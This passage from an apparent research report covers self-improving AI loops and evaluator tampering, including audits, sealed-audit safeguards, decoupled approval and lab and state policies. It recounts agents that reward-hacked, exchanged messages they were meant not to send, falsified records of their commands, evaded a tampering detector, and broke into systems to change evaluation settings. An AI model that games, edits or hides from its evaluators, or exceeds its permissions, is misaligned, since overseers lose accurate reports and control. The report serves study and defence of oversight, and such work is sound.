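| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.0 | 0.92 | 0.0 | 180.0 |

GPT-5.5's Breakout program passed all of its own tests but scored 7.4 in the game, about a quarter of the human reference. Across seven models and five games, every self-score was at least 0.70, but 15 of the 35 final programs did worse than random moves. In Pong, six of the seven programs finished with the lowest possible score.

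A program can legitimately earn a perfect self-score and still play badly, because a test might check only that the paddle moves towards the ball. The self-score becomes misleading when someone treats it as a measure of how well the program plays.

In some runs the model never found a good program, and in others it found one but made it worse with later edits. One DeepSeek-V4-Flash program for Breakout reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its self-score stayed near 1.00 throughout.

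### Did stronger models do better?

Guo and colleagues conclude that weaker models tend to damage strategies they have already found and keep easy tests. They consider stronger models more stable, but think these still misjudge how a program will perform under the hidden conditions.

The Breakout results only partly support this. In a smaller comparison that gave every condition the same number of attempts, GPT-5.5 fell 9.5 points from its best score to finish at 7.5, a loss of more than half. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell 5.8 points from its best and finished at 12.2.

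It is also unclear how much of the loss came from the tests. In the unprotected runs of that comparison, each new program replaced the previous one however badly it played. Guo and colleagues also tried a gate that used the agent's own tests to accept or reject each change, and restored the previous program and tests after a rejection. This raised GPT-5.5's final score from 7.5 to 19.9 and the four-model average from 7.7 to 13.9, so the agents' own tests evidently contained some useful information. But in the main experiment, the same kind of gate left GPT-5.5 at 7.2, slightly below its unprotected score of 7.4.

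Allowing the agents only to strengthen their tests did not help much either. Four of the six models in that comparison scored lower with this restriction than without it. A stricter test suite may still measure the wrong thing, because an agent can add demanding tests for situations that rarely arise in real play.

The ranking of models on Breakout is unreliable because there were only three runs per condition. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro averaged 19.1, but its best and worst runs were almost 36 points apart. Several things could explain the low scores, including the difficulty of writing a good Atari program by trial and error and the differences between the hidden and practice games. The results show that a self-score can stay high while performance is poor or falling, but not how much better each model would have done with sound tests. Guo and colleagues' sealed audit gives some indication of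 that.

### An audit of published runs

Agents in longer-running systems have also made questionable changes to their harnesses. Wang and colleagues used a language model to search for such changes in other researchers' published runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and three other systems. ADAS writes new agent designs as code, AFlow searches for better sequences of steps for an agent to follow, and ScientistOne carries out research tasks. It does not rewrite its own harness, but its agents can change the files and settings of their task.

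An edit counted as tampering if it broke any of seven obligations:

- A measurement must support the conclusion that people draw from it.
- A record must match what happened.
- A calculation or decision must follow the procedure that governs it.
- The agent must stay within its permissions.
- Protected files must remain intact.
- Each result must carry the correct source and version.
- Nothing that the evaluation requires may be missing.

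The auditors also had to say where the breach occurred among the loop's five operations, which range from running a variant to passing material to later rounds.

Nobody had verified which of the real edits were tampering, so Wang and colleagues first tested their auditors on planted examples. They had GPT-5.6 Sol insert pairs of edits into recorded changes from three of the systems. Both edits in a pair went in the same place and appeared to have the same purpose, but only one broke an obligation. For example, when a task times out, the harmless edit might record a failure, while the other might leave the task out of the average.

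The main audit used a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When it had to find the planted edits itself, Luna caught 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. Sol caught 86.7% and wrongly flagged 9.3%, but cost about 30 times as much.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Average number of findings still in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
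| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Lineage not recoverable |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some edits from the first ten iterations were still in the best agent after 80 to 100 iterations. Any harmful edits among them had survived both benchmark testing and later rewriting.

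### Why the audit does not show intent

Luna had to decide whether an edit broke an obligation, regardless of why the model made it or whether it helped the agent. An edit that leaves out timed-out tasks to stop a crash would get the same label as one that leaves them out to raise the agent's average.

An edit could also count as tampering without affecting any score that mattered. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the benchmark or the selection rules, and about 30% of the tampering findings concerned recording, including changes to logs. A misleading log is a real fault, but it did not necessarily help an agent survive selection.

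False alarms could also inflate these rates. Suppose an iteration contains three harmless edits that look as suspicious as the planted harmless ones, and Luna judges each independently. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.937³, or about 18%, which is close to AFlow's rate. With ten such edits, it is about 48%. Ordinary edits should cause fewer false alarms, because the planted ones were designed to resemble tampering. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, and such misses would lower the rates. But a system that changes more in each iteration gives Luna more to flag, so some of the difference between ADAS and AFlow may come from the size of their edits.

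The breakdown by type is less certain than the overall rates, because Luna identified the correct operation for only 40% of the planted tampering and the correct obligation for 46%, counting missed cases as errors. The finding that 59% of the problems in Hyperagents concerned evaluation therefore needs more checking.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination experiment is firmer evidence, but only about the one agent that stopped writing its log markers. Zhang and colleagues saw that the agent was still faking tool calls, so they knew its perfect score was false. They could not tell from this whether the model had meant to deceive the detector.

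### A research agent with a hidden grade

By contrast, AIDE², a self-improvement loop that Weco AI announced in July 2026, uses an evaluator outside the agent's control. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how one AI agent repeatedly rewrites the code of another, which works on AI research tasks such as training a model or improving an algorithm. The second agent sees a public score as it works, but a separate score on hidden data determines whether the rewrite is kept.

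In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The average hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. Every version had the same budget for each task, so a larger budget does not explain the later versions' higher scores.

The loop might have favoured agents that were better at exploiting tests, so Srikanth and colleagues checked the agents on a kind of task that had not been used to select them. The agents had to write faster versions of small programs that run on graphics chips, and they could measure each program's speed in isolation. The researchers then used the programs in real training runs to see how much of the measured speedup remained.

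By this measure, the reward-hacking rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 39% for an intermediate version and 32% for the last. The human-designed agent's rate was also 39%. There were only 38 test cases, so the first agent reward-hacked in 21 and the last in 12, three fewer than the human-designed agent. Figures from the July announcement differ somewhat. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) gives a fall from 63% to 34%.

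The Innermost Loop attributes the improvement to the hidden score, which the agent could not game. That is plausible, but testing it would require a matching run in which the agent could see the score. Srikanth and colleagues do not identify which rewrites made the difference. One candidate is an instruction, added to every request for code, that reminded the model that a private test existed and told it to prefer solutions that would generalise.

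The last agent's code also included a small patch to stop one task's hidden scoring script from crashing on every test case whenever a single case failed. In the terms used here, this was evaluator editing but probably not tampering, because the patch let the script work as intended.

The repair is only weak evidence that the system preferred honest evaluation, because it could also have raised the agent's score. A solution that failed one case could now earn credit for the others. If code inside the agent could change how a hidden script ran, the script was not completely isolated from the agent. An auditor comparing the code before and after would see that the agent had changed the scoring procedure, but would need to know about the crash to recognise the change as a repair.

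AIDE² also provides unclear evidence about recursion. In a separate experiment, one of the improved agents took over the rewriting. After three runs of 50 steps, the average score was 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the human-designed agent did the rewriting.

### A judge that stopped responding

An evaluator can stop working even if nobody edits or attacks it. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) reports an example from a platform that automatically improves AI agents already in use. Before the platform fine-tunes a model, a language-model judge rates the diversity of the training data from 0 to 1. The judge is instructed to reward data from many different starting tasks and penalise data that comes mostly from a few.

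The researchers gave the judge training sets built from three starting tasks. They raised the share of examples from the most common task from 33% to 83%, which should have lowered the score, but the judge returned 0.250 in all 40 runs. It gave the same score when they deleted all information about the imbalance from its instructions and input, so that information had not affected the score.

With six starting tasks, however, the same judge's average score fell from 0.938 to 0.371 as the imbalance grew. For another agent, its scores varied with three starting tasks but were constant with four, five and eight. Wang and Qi found constant scores in 9 of 37 configurations. The platform's usual judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced all nine, but it also judged 33 of the 37 configurations, so the count alone doesn't show that it was worse than the others. Stronger evidence is that two larger models'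 scores did vary across the same inputs.

Wang and Qi call this silent gate collapse. The platform's operators had assumed that the judge worked because it always returned a score, and there was no error message. The company's gateway had a similar fault. It passed on requests for a fixed output format without including the format, and it reported no problem.

A more exact instruction fixed the judge's fault. When the prompt said to give a score of at most 0.10 if one task supplied more than half the examples, the judge did so in all 30 matched runs. With the original wording, it never scored that low in 30 runs.

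The constant score in this case came from an ordinary combination of model, prompt and data. This matters for interpreting the other cases, because people who found a constant score in a loop that could edit its evaluator might suspect tampering. Changing the judge or request format can alter an evaluator without anyone recording it as an edit, and the loop would keep using the scores.

### Agents that went after the scorer

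In 2024, researchers still had to set up reward tampering deliberately. Denison and colleagues, in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained a model on a series of tasks it could cheat on, then gave it access to its own reward code. The model rewrote the code in fewer than 1% of trials. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were looking for ways to interfere with an evaluation they had no permission to change.

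The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a string of data called a flag. The test's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

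According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they could produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read about the test and believed the scorer would also check how they obtained the flag, so they began looking for a way to make any flag look legitimate.

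The agents worked on three kinds of interference: replacing the target software with an easier version, changing the records of their own actions, and tampering with the grading. About 700 of them joined the break-in at Hugging Face. METR thinks they did so mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents successfully falsified parts of the record, so that it showed a different command from the one that had run. The changes were all small, and they brought no benefit because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

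The most direct change to an evaluation came on July 19. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), five agents built on the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI's August summary says agents gained full control of a research cluster but does not mention the settings or the code. METR's investigation covered events only up to July 13, so its findings about the agents' motives are based on earlier, related activity.

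Those findings are still the best evidence of intent in any of these cases, because METR could read the agents' reasoning as well as see their actions. Agents wrote openly about getting the scorer to accept their cheats. Some recognised that attacking another company was outside their task and continued anyway. Others refused, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't" after reading the messages about Hugging Face.

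METR's figures are estimates. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A small part of the activity was missing from their data. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the report.

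The rates may not apply to OpenAI's products, because the agents ran with reduced safeguards. In a later test, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

The incident did not happen inside a self-improvement loop, since no later version of an agent was kept because of a falsified score. But training may have contributed to it. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files or evaluation code became more common during one of the training runs for the model responsible for most of the incident, and that training reinforced this behaviour. In one case, an agent asked to recreate a software package copied the original into its answer and received a high reward.

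This links gaming an evaluator to tampering with it, two failures that the critical-step argument treats separately. OpenAI had not given the agents permission to edit the training evaluator, but rewarding successful cheating could still make models more likely to look for ways around the next evaluator. A loop might therefore go from gaming its tests to tampering with them, without anyone deciding to let the system change them.

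### Capability, freedom and time

The argument about compounding errors concerns a capable system whose altered evaluator is used to select its later versions over many rounds. None of these cases met all of those conditions.

| Case | Control over the evaluator | Length | Did an altered evaluator choose later versions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari programs without protection | Agents rewrote their own tests | 10 rounds | No, new versions replaced old ones regardless of their scores |
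| Darwin Gödel Machine, hallucination experiment | An agent corrupted the detector's input | Perfect score after 2 modifications | The detector was intact, but false scores could guide selection |
| AIDE² | Hidden score, apart from one repaired script | 99 rewrites | The repair may have affected one task's score |
| Silent gate collapse | Nobody edited the judge | Repeated tests of single decisions | No |
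| OpenAI's agents | Agents took access without permission | Several days | No |

The small models that graded themselves in the 2025 wireheading experiment controlled their reward for 500 rounds of training, but they worked only on simple tasks and could not redesign the evaluation. The audited runs lasted up to 100 iterations, but the audit could not establish how many of the edits affected selection.

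Guo and colleagues ran the closest experiment to the one needed to test the argument. They let a capable model rewrite both its program and its tests, and used those tests to select which version to keep. In the comparison with equal numbers of attempts, the programs finished only 0.5 points below their best on average, so errors did not build up much in that time. But this was a small pilot with one game, and ten rounds may be too few to show a slow decline.

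A longer version could test the main views against each other. Researchers could start two capable agents from the same code and run each for 100 rounds, letting one rewrite its tests and keeping the other's fixed. A hidden evaluation would score both without influencing either loop. If the first agent's hidden score kept falling while its ability to produce working code grew, that would support the worry about compounding errors. If its hidden score and coding ability both levelled off, that would fit the view that a loop without an outside standard stalls.

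## Safeguards that keep the evaluation out of the system's reach

In their Atari experiments, Guo and colleagues also tried a safeguard. They let the agent keep writing its own tests, but decided on each new version using a sealed audit, a test that the agent could neither write nor read.

### How the sealed audit works

1. The agent submits a new program and a new set of tests.
2. The system checks that the submission runs. It records the agent's self-score but doesn't use it in the decision.
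3. The current program and the new one both play the same hidden games. These are separate from the agent's practice games and from the final evaluation.
4. The system accepts the new program if its audit score is at most slightly lower than the current program's.
5. After a rejection, the system restores both the current program and its tests.
6. The agent learns only whether the system accepted its submission.

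If b is the current program's audit score and c is the new one's, the system accepts the change when

c ≥ b − max(δ, ρ|b|)

where δ is a fixed tolerance and ρ a proportional one. Suppose b is 20, δ is 1 and ρ is 10%. The tolerance is then 2 points, so the new program needs at least 18.

Game scores depend partly on luck, so a gate with no tolerance would reject many programs that were just as good as the current one. But a tolerance can let small losses add up, because each new program is compared only with the current one. With a tolerance of 5%, a score of 100 could fall to about 60 over ten accepted changes. Also comparing each new program with the best earlier one would prevent this.

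Each part of the design blocks a different way around the audit. The agent can't choose easy games because it doesn't write the audit, and it can't tailor a program to games it never sees. A numerical score would give it a new target to optimize, so it receives only one bit of feedback. Restoring the old tests along with the program prevents a rejected submission from leaving weaker tests behind.

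### How much the audit helped

GPT-5.5's results on Breakout show the difference between the acceptance rules. Each average comes from three runs.

| Acceptance rule | Average final score | Gap between best and worst run |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| The agent may only strengthen its tests | 7.2 | 0.4 |
| A new program must beat a trivial one | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| The agent's own tests decide | 7.2 | 0.4 |
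| Sealed audit | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Same audit, but the agent sees its scores | 8.3 | 2.6 |

The sealed audit roughly doubled the average, but the runs varied widely. Given these averages and gaps, the worst audited run can't have scored much above 10, and the best unprotected run must have scored about 10 or more. Three runs per rule are too few to estimate the benefit reliably.

The other models showed a similar pattern. All six models in the comparison did better with the audit than without protection. Revealing the audit scores lowered the average for five of them and left the sixth unchanged. The size of that effect is also uncertain. Gemini-3-Flash's average fell only from 30.0 to 28.0. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro's fell from 35.1 to 12.7, but its audited runs were 52 points apart.

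Part of the benefit came from being able to reject a change. In the smaller comparison, which gave each setup the same number of attempts, the four-model average was 15.4 with the sealed audit, 13.9 when the agents' own tests decided, and 7.7 without a gate. So the agents' own tests produced about four-fifths of the improvement without any hidden test. The main experiment showed a larger advantage for the audit, but didn't hold the number of attempts equal. The evidence is therefore stronger for rejecting bad changes and restoring the old version than for hiding the test.

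In three other games, the audit improved 9 of 12 results and left 2 unchanged. GPT-5.5's score in Space Invaders rose from 272 to 640, still below the human reference of 1,669.

The audit can also accept a worse program. In a longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it accepted one that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the final evaluation score from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later proposals, which prevented further losses, but the better program had already been replaced.

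### When the loop reuses a hidden test

Even one bit per round gives a proposer information it can use to predict a hidden gate's decisions, as Moser and colleagues warn. Ten rounds can produce at most 1,024 patterns of answers, too few to reveal much about a complicated test. Over hundreds of rounds, an agent that changed one feature at a time could learn a good deal about what the audit rewards. Guo and colleagues' runs were too short to show how quickly this would happen.

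Over many rounds, a gate can accept a harmful change by chance, even if the agent learns nothing. Suppose the gate has a 1% chance of accepting a harmful change in each round. Over 100 independent rounds, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, the chance in each round would have to be about 0.05%.

Lu therefore treats the selection of successors as a statistical problem with its own error budget, separate from the reliability of any one check. One way to stay within it is to run the old and new versions side by side on fresh cases each time. Lu also requires an allowance for differences between the test and actual use, which people must justify independently. New random games take almost no effort to generate, but in a loop that writes research papers, fresh cases might require experts to assess new work every round.

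Fresh cases don't reveal abilities that a short time limit hides, so a loop also needs the occasional longer evaluation that Moser and colleagues recommend. An evaluation with a limit 20 times as long, run once every 20 rounds, would double the total evaluation time. The loss of an ability could go unnoticed for up to 20 rounds, so the loop would need to keep every version from that period. The longer evaluation would still miss answers that took longer than its own limit.

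### Requiring a proof

A hidden test provides only evidence that a change is an improvement. The Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's theoretical design from 2003, requires a proof. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what its designers know about the environment, and its utility function, u. While it works on its ordinary tasks, it also searches through possible proofs. It switches to new code only after proving that

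u(switch now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching)

A system that keeps its present code may still find a better change later, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting. The proof also has to account for every later change the new code might make.

The machine can rewrite any part of its software, including the proof searcher and the utility function. But it can adopt a new utility function only if it proves that the change is better according to the old one. Suppose the present function counts chess games won and the proposed one always gives the maximum score. The machine would have to prove that adopting the new function leads to more wins, which it normally couldn't do. It might, however, be able to prove that a faster program for calculating the same function would save time.

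The gate is sound because the machine can build a proof only from its axioms, fixed rules of inference and recorded facts about its own state. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, because contradictory axioms would let the machine prove that any change was useful. Even with consistent axioms, a valid proof could justify a harmful change if the axioms are wrong about the world or the utility function is wrong.

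Such a gate also rejects infinitely many improvements, because true statements can lack a proof. For example, Moser and colleagues use a simple score that is 1 if a program eventually outputs 1 and 0 otherwise. Proving that a new program is better requires proving that the old one will never output 1, even though the old one may run forever.

A computer could work through all possible proofs and list every change the gate would ever accept. If that list contained every genuine improvement, a computer could use it to list every program that never outputs 1, which no computer can do. The list must be missing infinitely many improvements, because if it were missing only finitely many, someone could add them by hand and complete it.

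Proofs are most practical for narrow changes. Schmidhuber gives the example of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast. Such a change may be easy to justify without calculating the machine's exact future reward. It is much harder to prove that a coding agent will write better software for its users. The Darwin Gödel Machine, despite its name, uses benchmark scores instead of proofs.

### Protecting the verifier

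A sealed audit works only if the agent can't reach the computer that runs it. The OpenAI agents that changed evaluation settings in July 2026 had no permission to do so. Agents can often exploit the program that grades them even without breaking into anything. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks. On 22% of the tasks, the models found a way to earn credit without doing the work.

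Zeng and colleagues first separate the agent's workspace from the verifier's. The system copies only the files the task calls for into a fresh workspace containing the verifier, so any other changes the agent made aren't carried over. It identifies which files to copy by running a reference solution and seeing what changes.

Separate workspaces protect the verifier's code but not its input. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that stopped writing its log markers would still have defeated the detector, because the detector had to read the log.

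Zeng and colleagues therefore add a repair loop. One model looks for ways to earn credit dishonestly, and another repairs the verifier or changes which files it receives. Each repair must pass a review, accept known honest solutions, and leave the task solvable for a model that attempts it from scratch. The first model then searches the repaired version for weaknesses.

GPT-5.6 Luna repaired verifiers for 102 tasks in Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Three stronger models then tried to cheat. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

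| Attacking model | Can it read the verifier? | Original | Separate workspaces | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 43.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 82.4% | 89.9% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 23.2% | 19.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 83.3% | 78.4% | 40.2% |

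Keeping the verifier separate did little to stop models from cheating if they could read it. Repairs helped, but 40% to 63% of these models' attempts still succeeded. The models had instructions to cheat, so these rates don't measure how often they would cheat in ordinary work. They are still a reason to keep a verifier secret as well as separate. In many self-improvement loops, the agent can read its own tests, and in some it writes them.

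The repairs changed success rates on legitimate attempts by no more than about two percentage points. The checks on each repair seem to matter. In a comparison where attacks were collected first and followed by a single repair, leaving out the checks reduced success on legitimate attempts from 93.8% to 83.0%.

This repair loop is also an example of AI systems editing an evaluator. The task instructions stay fixed, and known honest solutions limit what a repair can reject. Both serve as anchors, much like the labelled examples in the Red Queen Gödel Machine. These anchors are only partly independent, because models produced many of the honest solutions and judged whether they were legitimate.

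### When a system may act without a person

No gate is perfect, so people also need to be able to undo mistakes. Wang and Qi, of the software company Uniphore, propose a rule for platforms that automatically improve agents already in use. A change may go live without human approval only if the platform has kept the old version and has measured its verifier's strength and found it adequate. Otherwise, the platform rejects the change and records what is missing.

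They measure strength by comparing the verifier's decisions with those of a trusted reference. In one test, a language-model judge assessed 80 attempts at airline customer-service tasks. It correctly passed 30 and correctly failed 38, but it also passed 4 bad attempts and failed 8 good ones. Its Matthews correlation, a measure of agreement, was

(30 × 38 − 4 × 8) / √(34 × 38 × 42 × 46) ≈ 0.70

A perfect verifier scores 1, and one that always gives the same answer scores 0. Accuracy can be misleading because, if 90% of attempts were good, a verifier that passed everything would be right 90% of the time but catch none of the bad ones.

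All four wrongly passed attempts came from the same task, which suggests the errors were systematic rather than random. With so few tasks, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 1.00.

Wang and Qi then tested whether they could undo changes to an agent's instructions. Restoring a saved copy returned the agent to its original behaviour, within normal variation. Without one, the system had to write new instructions to reverse the change, and the outcomes of about 16% of tasks then differed by more than normal variation. But restoring a saved copy can't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as wrongly issuing a refund. While changes were live, they altered the outcomes of 17% of tasks by more than normal variation.

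The evidence on verifier strength is weaker. Less accurate verifiers tended to choose worse changes, but with only 20 test tasks this could easily have been chance. Wang and Qi don't propose a general minimum for verifier accuracy, because the right threshold depends on the platform and the cost of a mistake. Their platform allows unattended edits to instructions, tools and skills, though they tested only edits to instructions. Changes to model weights require human approval.

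A new evaluator has no measured strength, so under this rule the loop would have to wait until someone had compared the evaluator with a trusted reference. The system would also need to be unable to change that reference or delete the saved versions. Wang and Qi don't consider agents that would try to do either, because their rule is only for ordinary mistakes.

### Removing the incentive to tamper

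The safeguards so far restrict what an agent can do, but designers can also try to build an agent that has nothing to gain from tampering with its evaluation. The realistic agent judges changes by its present utility function, so if it foresees the consequences, it has no reason to adopt a function that is easier to satisfy. This protects people only if the agent was given the right function to begin with.

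Such an agent may also resist learning its goal gradually from people. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes to avoid this by having the agent treat reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function.

The agent makes two predictions about the reward r in each state s. B(r | s) is the probability of seeing that reward, including any effect of tampering. C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility function would give that reward, according to the agent's current beliefs. The agent may take an action only if

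B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every possible reward and every state the action might lead to. Suppose a chess agent thinks a position is equally likely to be a win, a draw or a loss. If it rigs its sensor to report a win, B gives a win a probability of 1, but C still gives it one-third. The mismatch rules out the action, even if the designers never thought of that way to tamper.

Everitt and Hutter show what could happen without this constraint. Suppose the agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The agent could lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report 1. It would take the report as proof that losing is worth 1, so it expects this plan to be worth 1.

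With the constraint, it can't plan to deceive itself. It values losing at

2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3

and prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from honest rewards, because the constraint applies to what it expects before acting, not to what it concludes afterwards.

The result assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is intact, that at least one action is always allowed, and that the sensor stays intact unless the agent deliberately interferes. It covers only a single action followed by a single reward. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to extend it to longer sequences and whether approximate agreement is enough. In practice, a trained model's two predictions would rarely match exactly, and any tolerance for mismatch might let some tampering through.

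### Judging an action the agent did not take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) separate the action an agent takes from the one people judge. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks for approval of the other, and training uses only that approval.

Suppose the agent works half the time and tampers the other half. Working deserves a score of 1, while tampering deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score the system records. In ordinary training, tampering earns 10 and working earns 1, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the agent tampers half the time whichever action it asks about, so tampering adds an average of 5 to both scores. Working then averages 6 and tampering 5, which preserves the one-point advantage of working.

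Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the feedback, so an agent could change the feedback by moving the blocks. Each result is the average of two or three training runs.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
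| Ordinary learning with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

A second version of decoupled approval, based on a different learning algorithm, tampered in 12% of episodes, compared with 26% for the same algorithm without decoupling. The approval methods achieved most of their improvement over ordinary learning even without decoupling. Under these methods, an agent considers only the current step, so it has no reason to set up future chances to tamper.

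The penalty failed because the agent learned to avoid the detector by moving the blocks a little at a time. It tampered undetected in 46% of episodes, even though the detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. A detector's record against past cheating is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as part of a training target.

Decoupled approval needs accurate judgements of each action's long-term consequences. In the experiment, a network trained on the true rewards made these judgements, but people would often find them difficult to make. The proof also assumes that tampering affects the scores of all actions equally, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong an assumption for many real situations. If tampering adds 10 to the score only when the question is about tampering, then in the earlier example working scores 1 on average and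 tampering scores 5, so the agent learns to tamper.

A self-improvement loop may keep a version that corrupted its score by accident, so removing the motive to tamper isn't enough. The loop can borrow decoupled approval's idea of judging a change before running it, so that the change can't influence its own approval. It would still need a secure test to find faults that appear only when the new version runs.

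### Who may change the test for the next model?

AI companies use both tests and human judgment to decide whether to train or release a model. If models write the tests or analyse the results, the company needs a rule about who may change either.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective July 8) sets a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also applies if AI progress doubles in speed, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. METR's October estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace is close to that doubling, though the two may use different baselines.

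At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, including suspicious behaviour by its own models. It also plans to assess its models' alignment, test its own auditing methods, and publish risk reports that at least one independent expert has reviewed.

Anthropic recognises in its policy that AI systems inside a company could manipulate how the company trains their successors and the evidence it uses to judge their safety. It recommends that the whole industry restrict what models can access, review code, and consider that much of the key evidence might be unreliable. But it doesn't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if competitors don't.

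None of these measures specifies who may change a test, whether a model may write the test for its successor, or whether the company must keep the old test for comparison. An outside reviewer might notice a suspicious change, but would need the earlier tests and results to judge its effect. The AI that searches the logs may also miss problems if it shares the blind spots of the models it monitors.

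OpenAI and Google DeepMind also define thresholds for automated research. The highest self-improvement level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is fully automated AI research, and OpenAI says it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) has one level for AI that substantially accelerates AI development and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI. These thresholds are based on what a model can do and don't specify who controls the tests of those capabilities.

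Company policies also served as a foundation for two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. GovAI also notes that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place.

| State law | In force | Main requirements for large developers |
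|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

The New York deadlines come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois audit requirement comes from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

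California's law comes closest to addressing who controls the evaluator. It requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If a model deceives its developer to undermine monitoring, that can also count as a critical incident. Developers would therefore have to consider some forms of evaluator tampering.

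None of the requirements listed here specifies who may approve a change to a company's tests, so the company decides. An Illinois auditor could check whether a developer had followed its published framework. But if the framework had no rule about changing tests, a developer that let a model rewrite them might still pass the audit.
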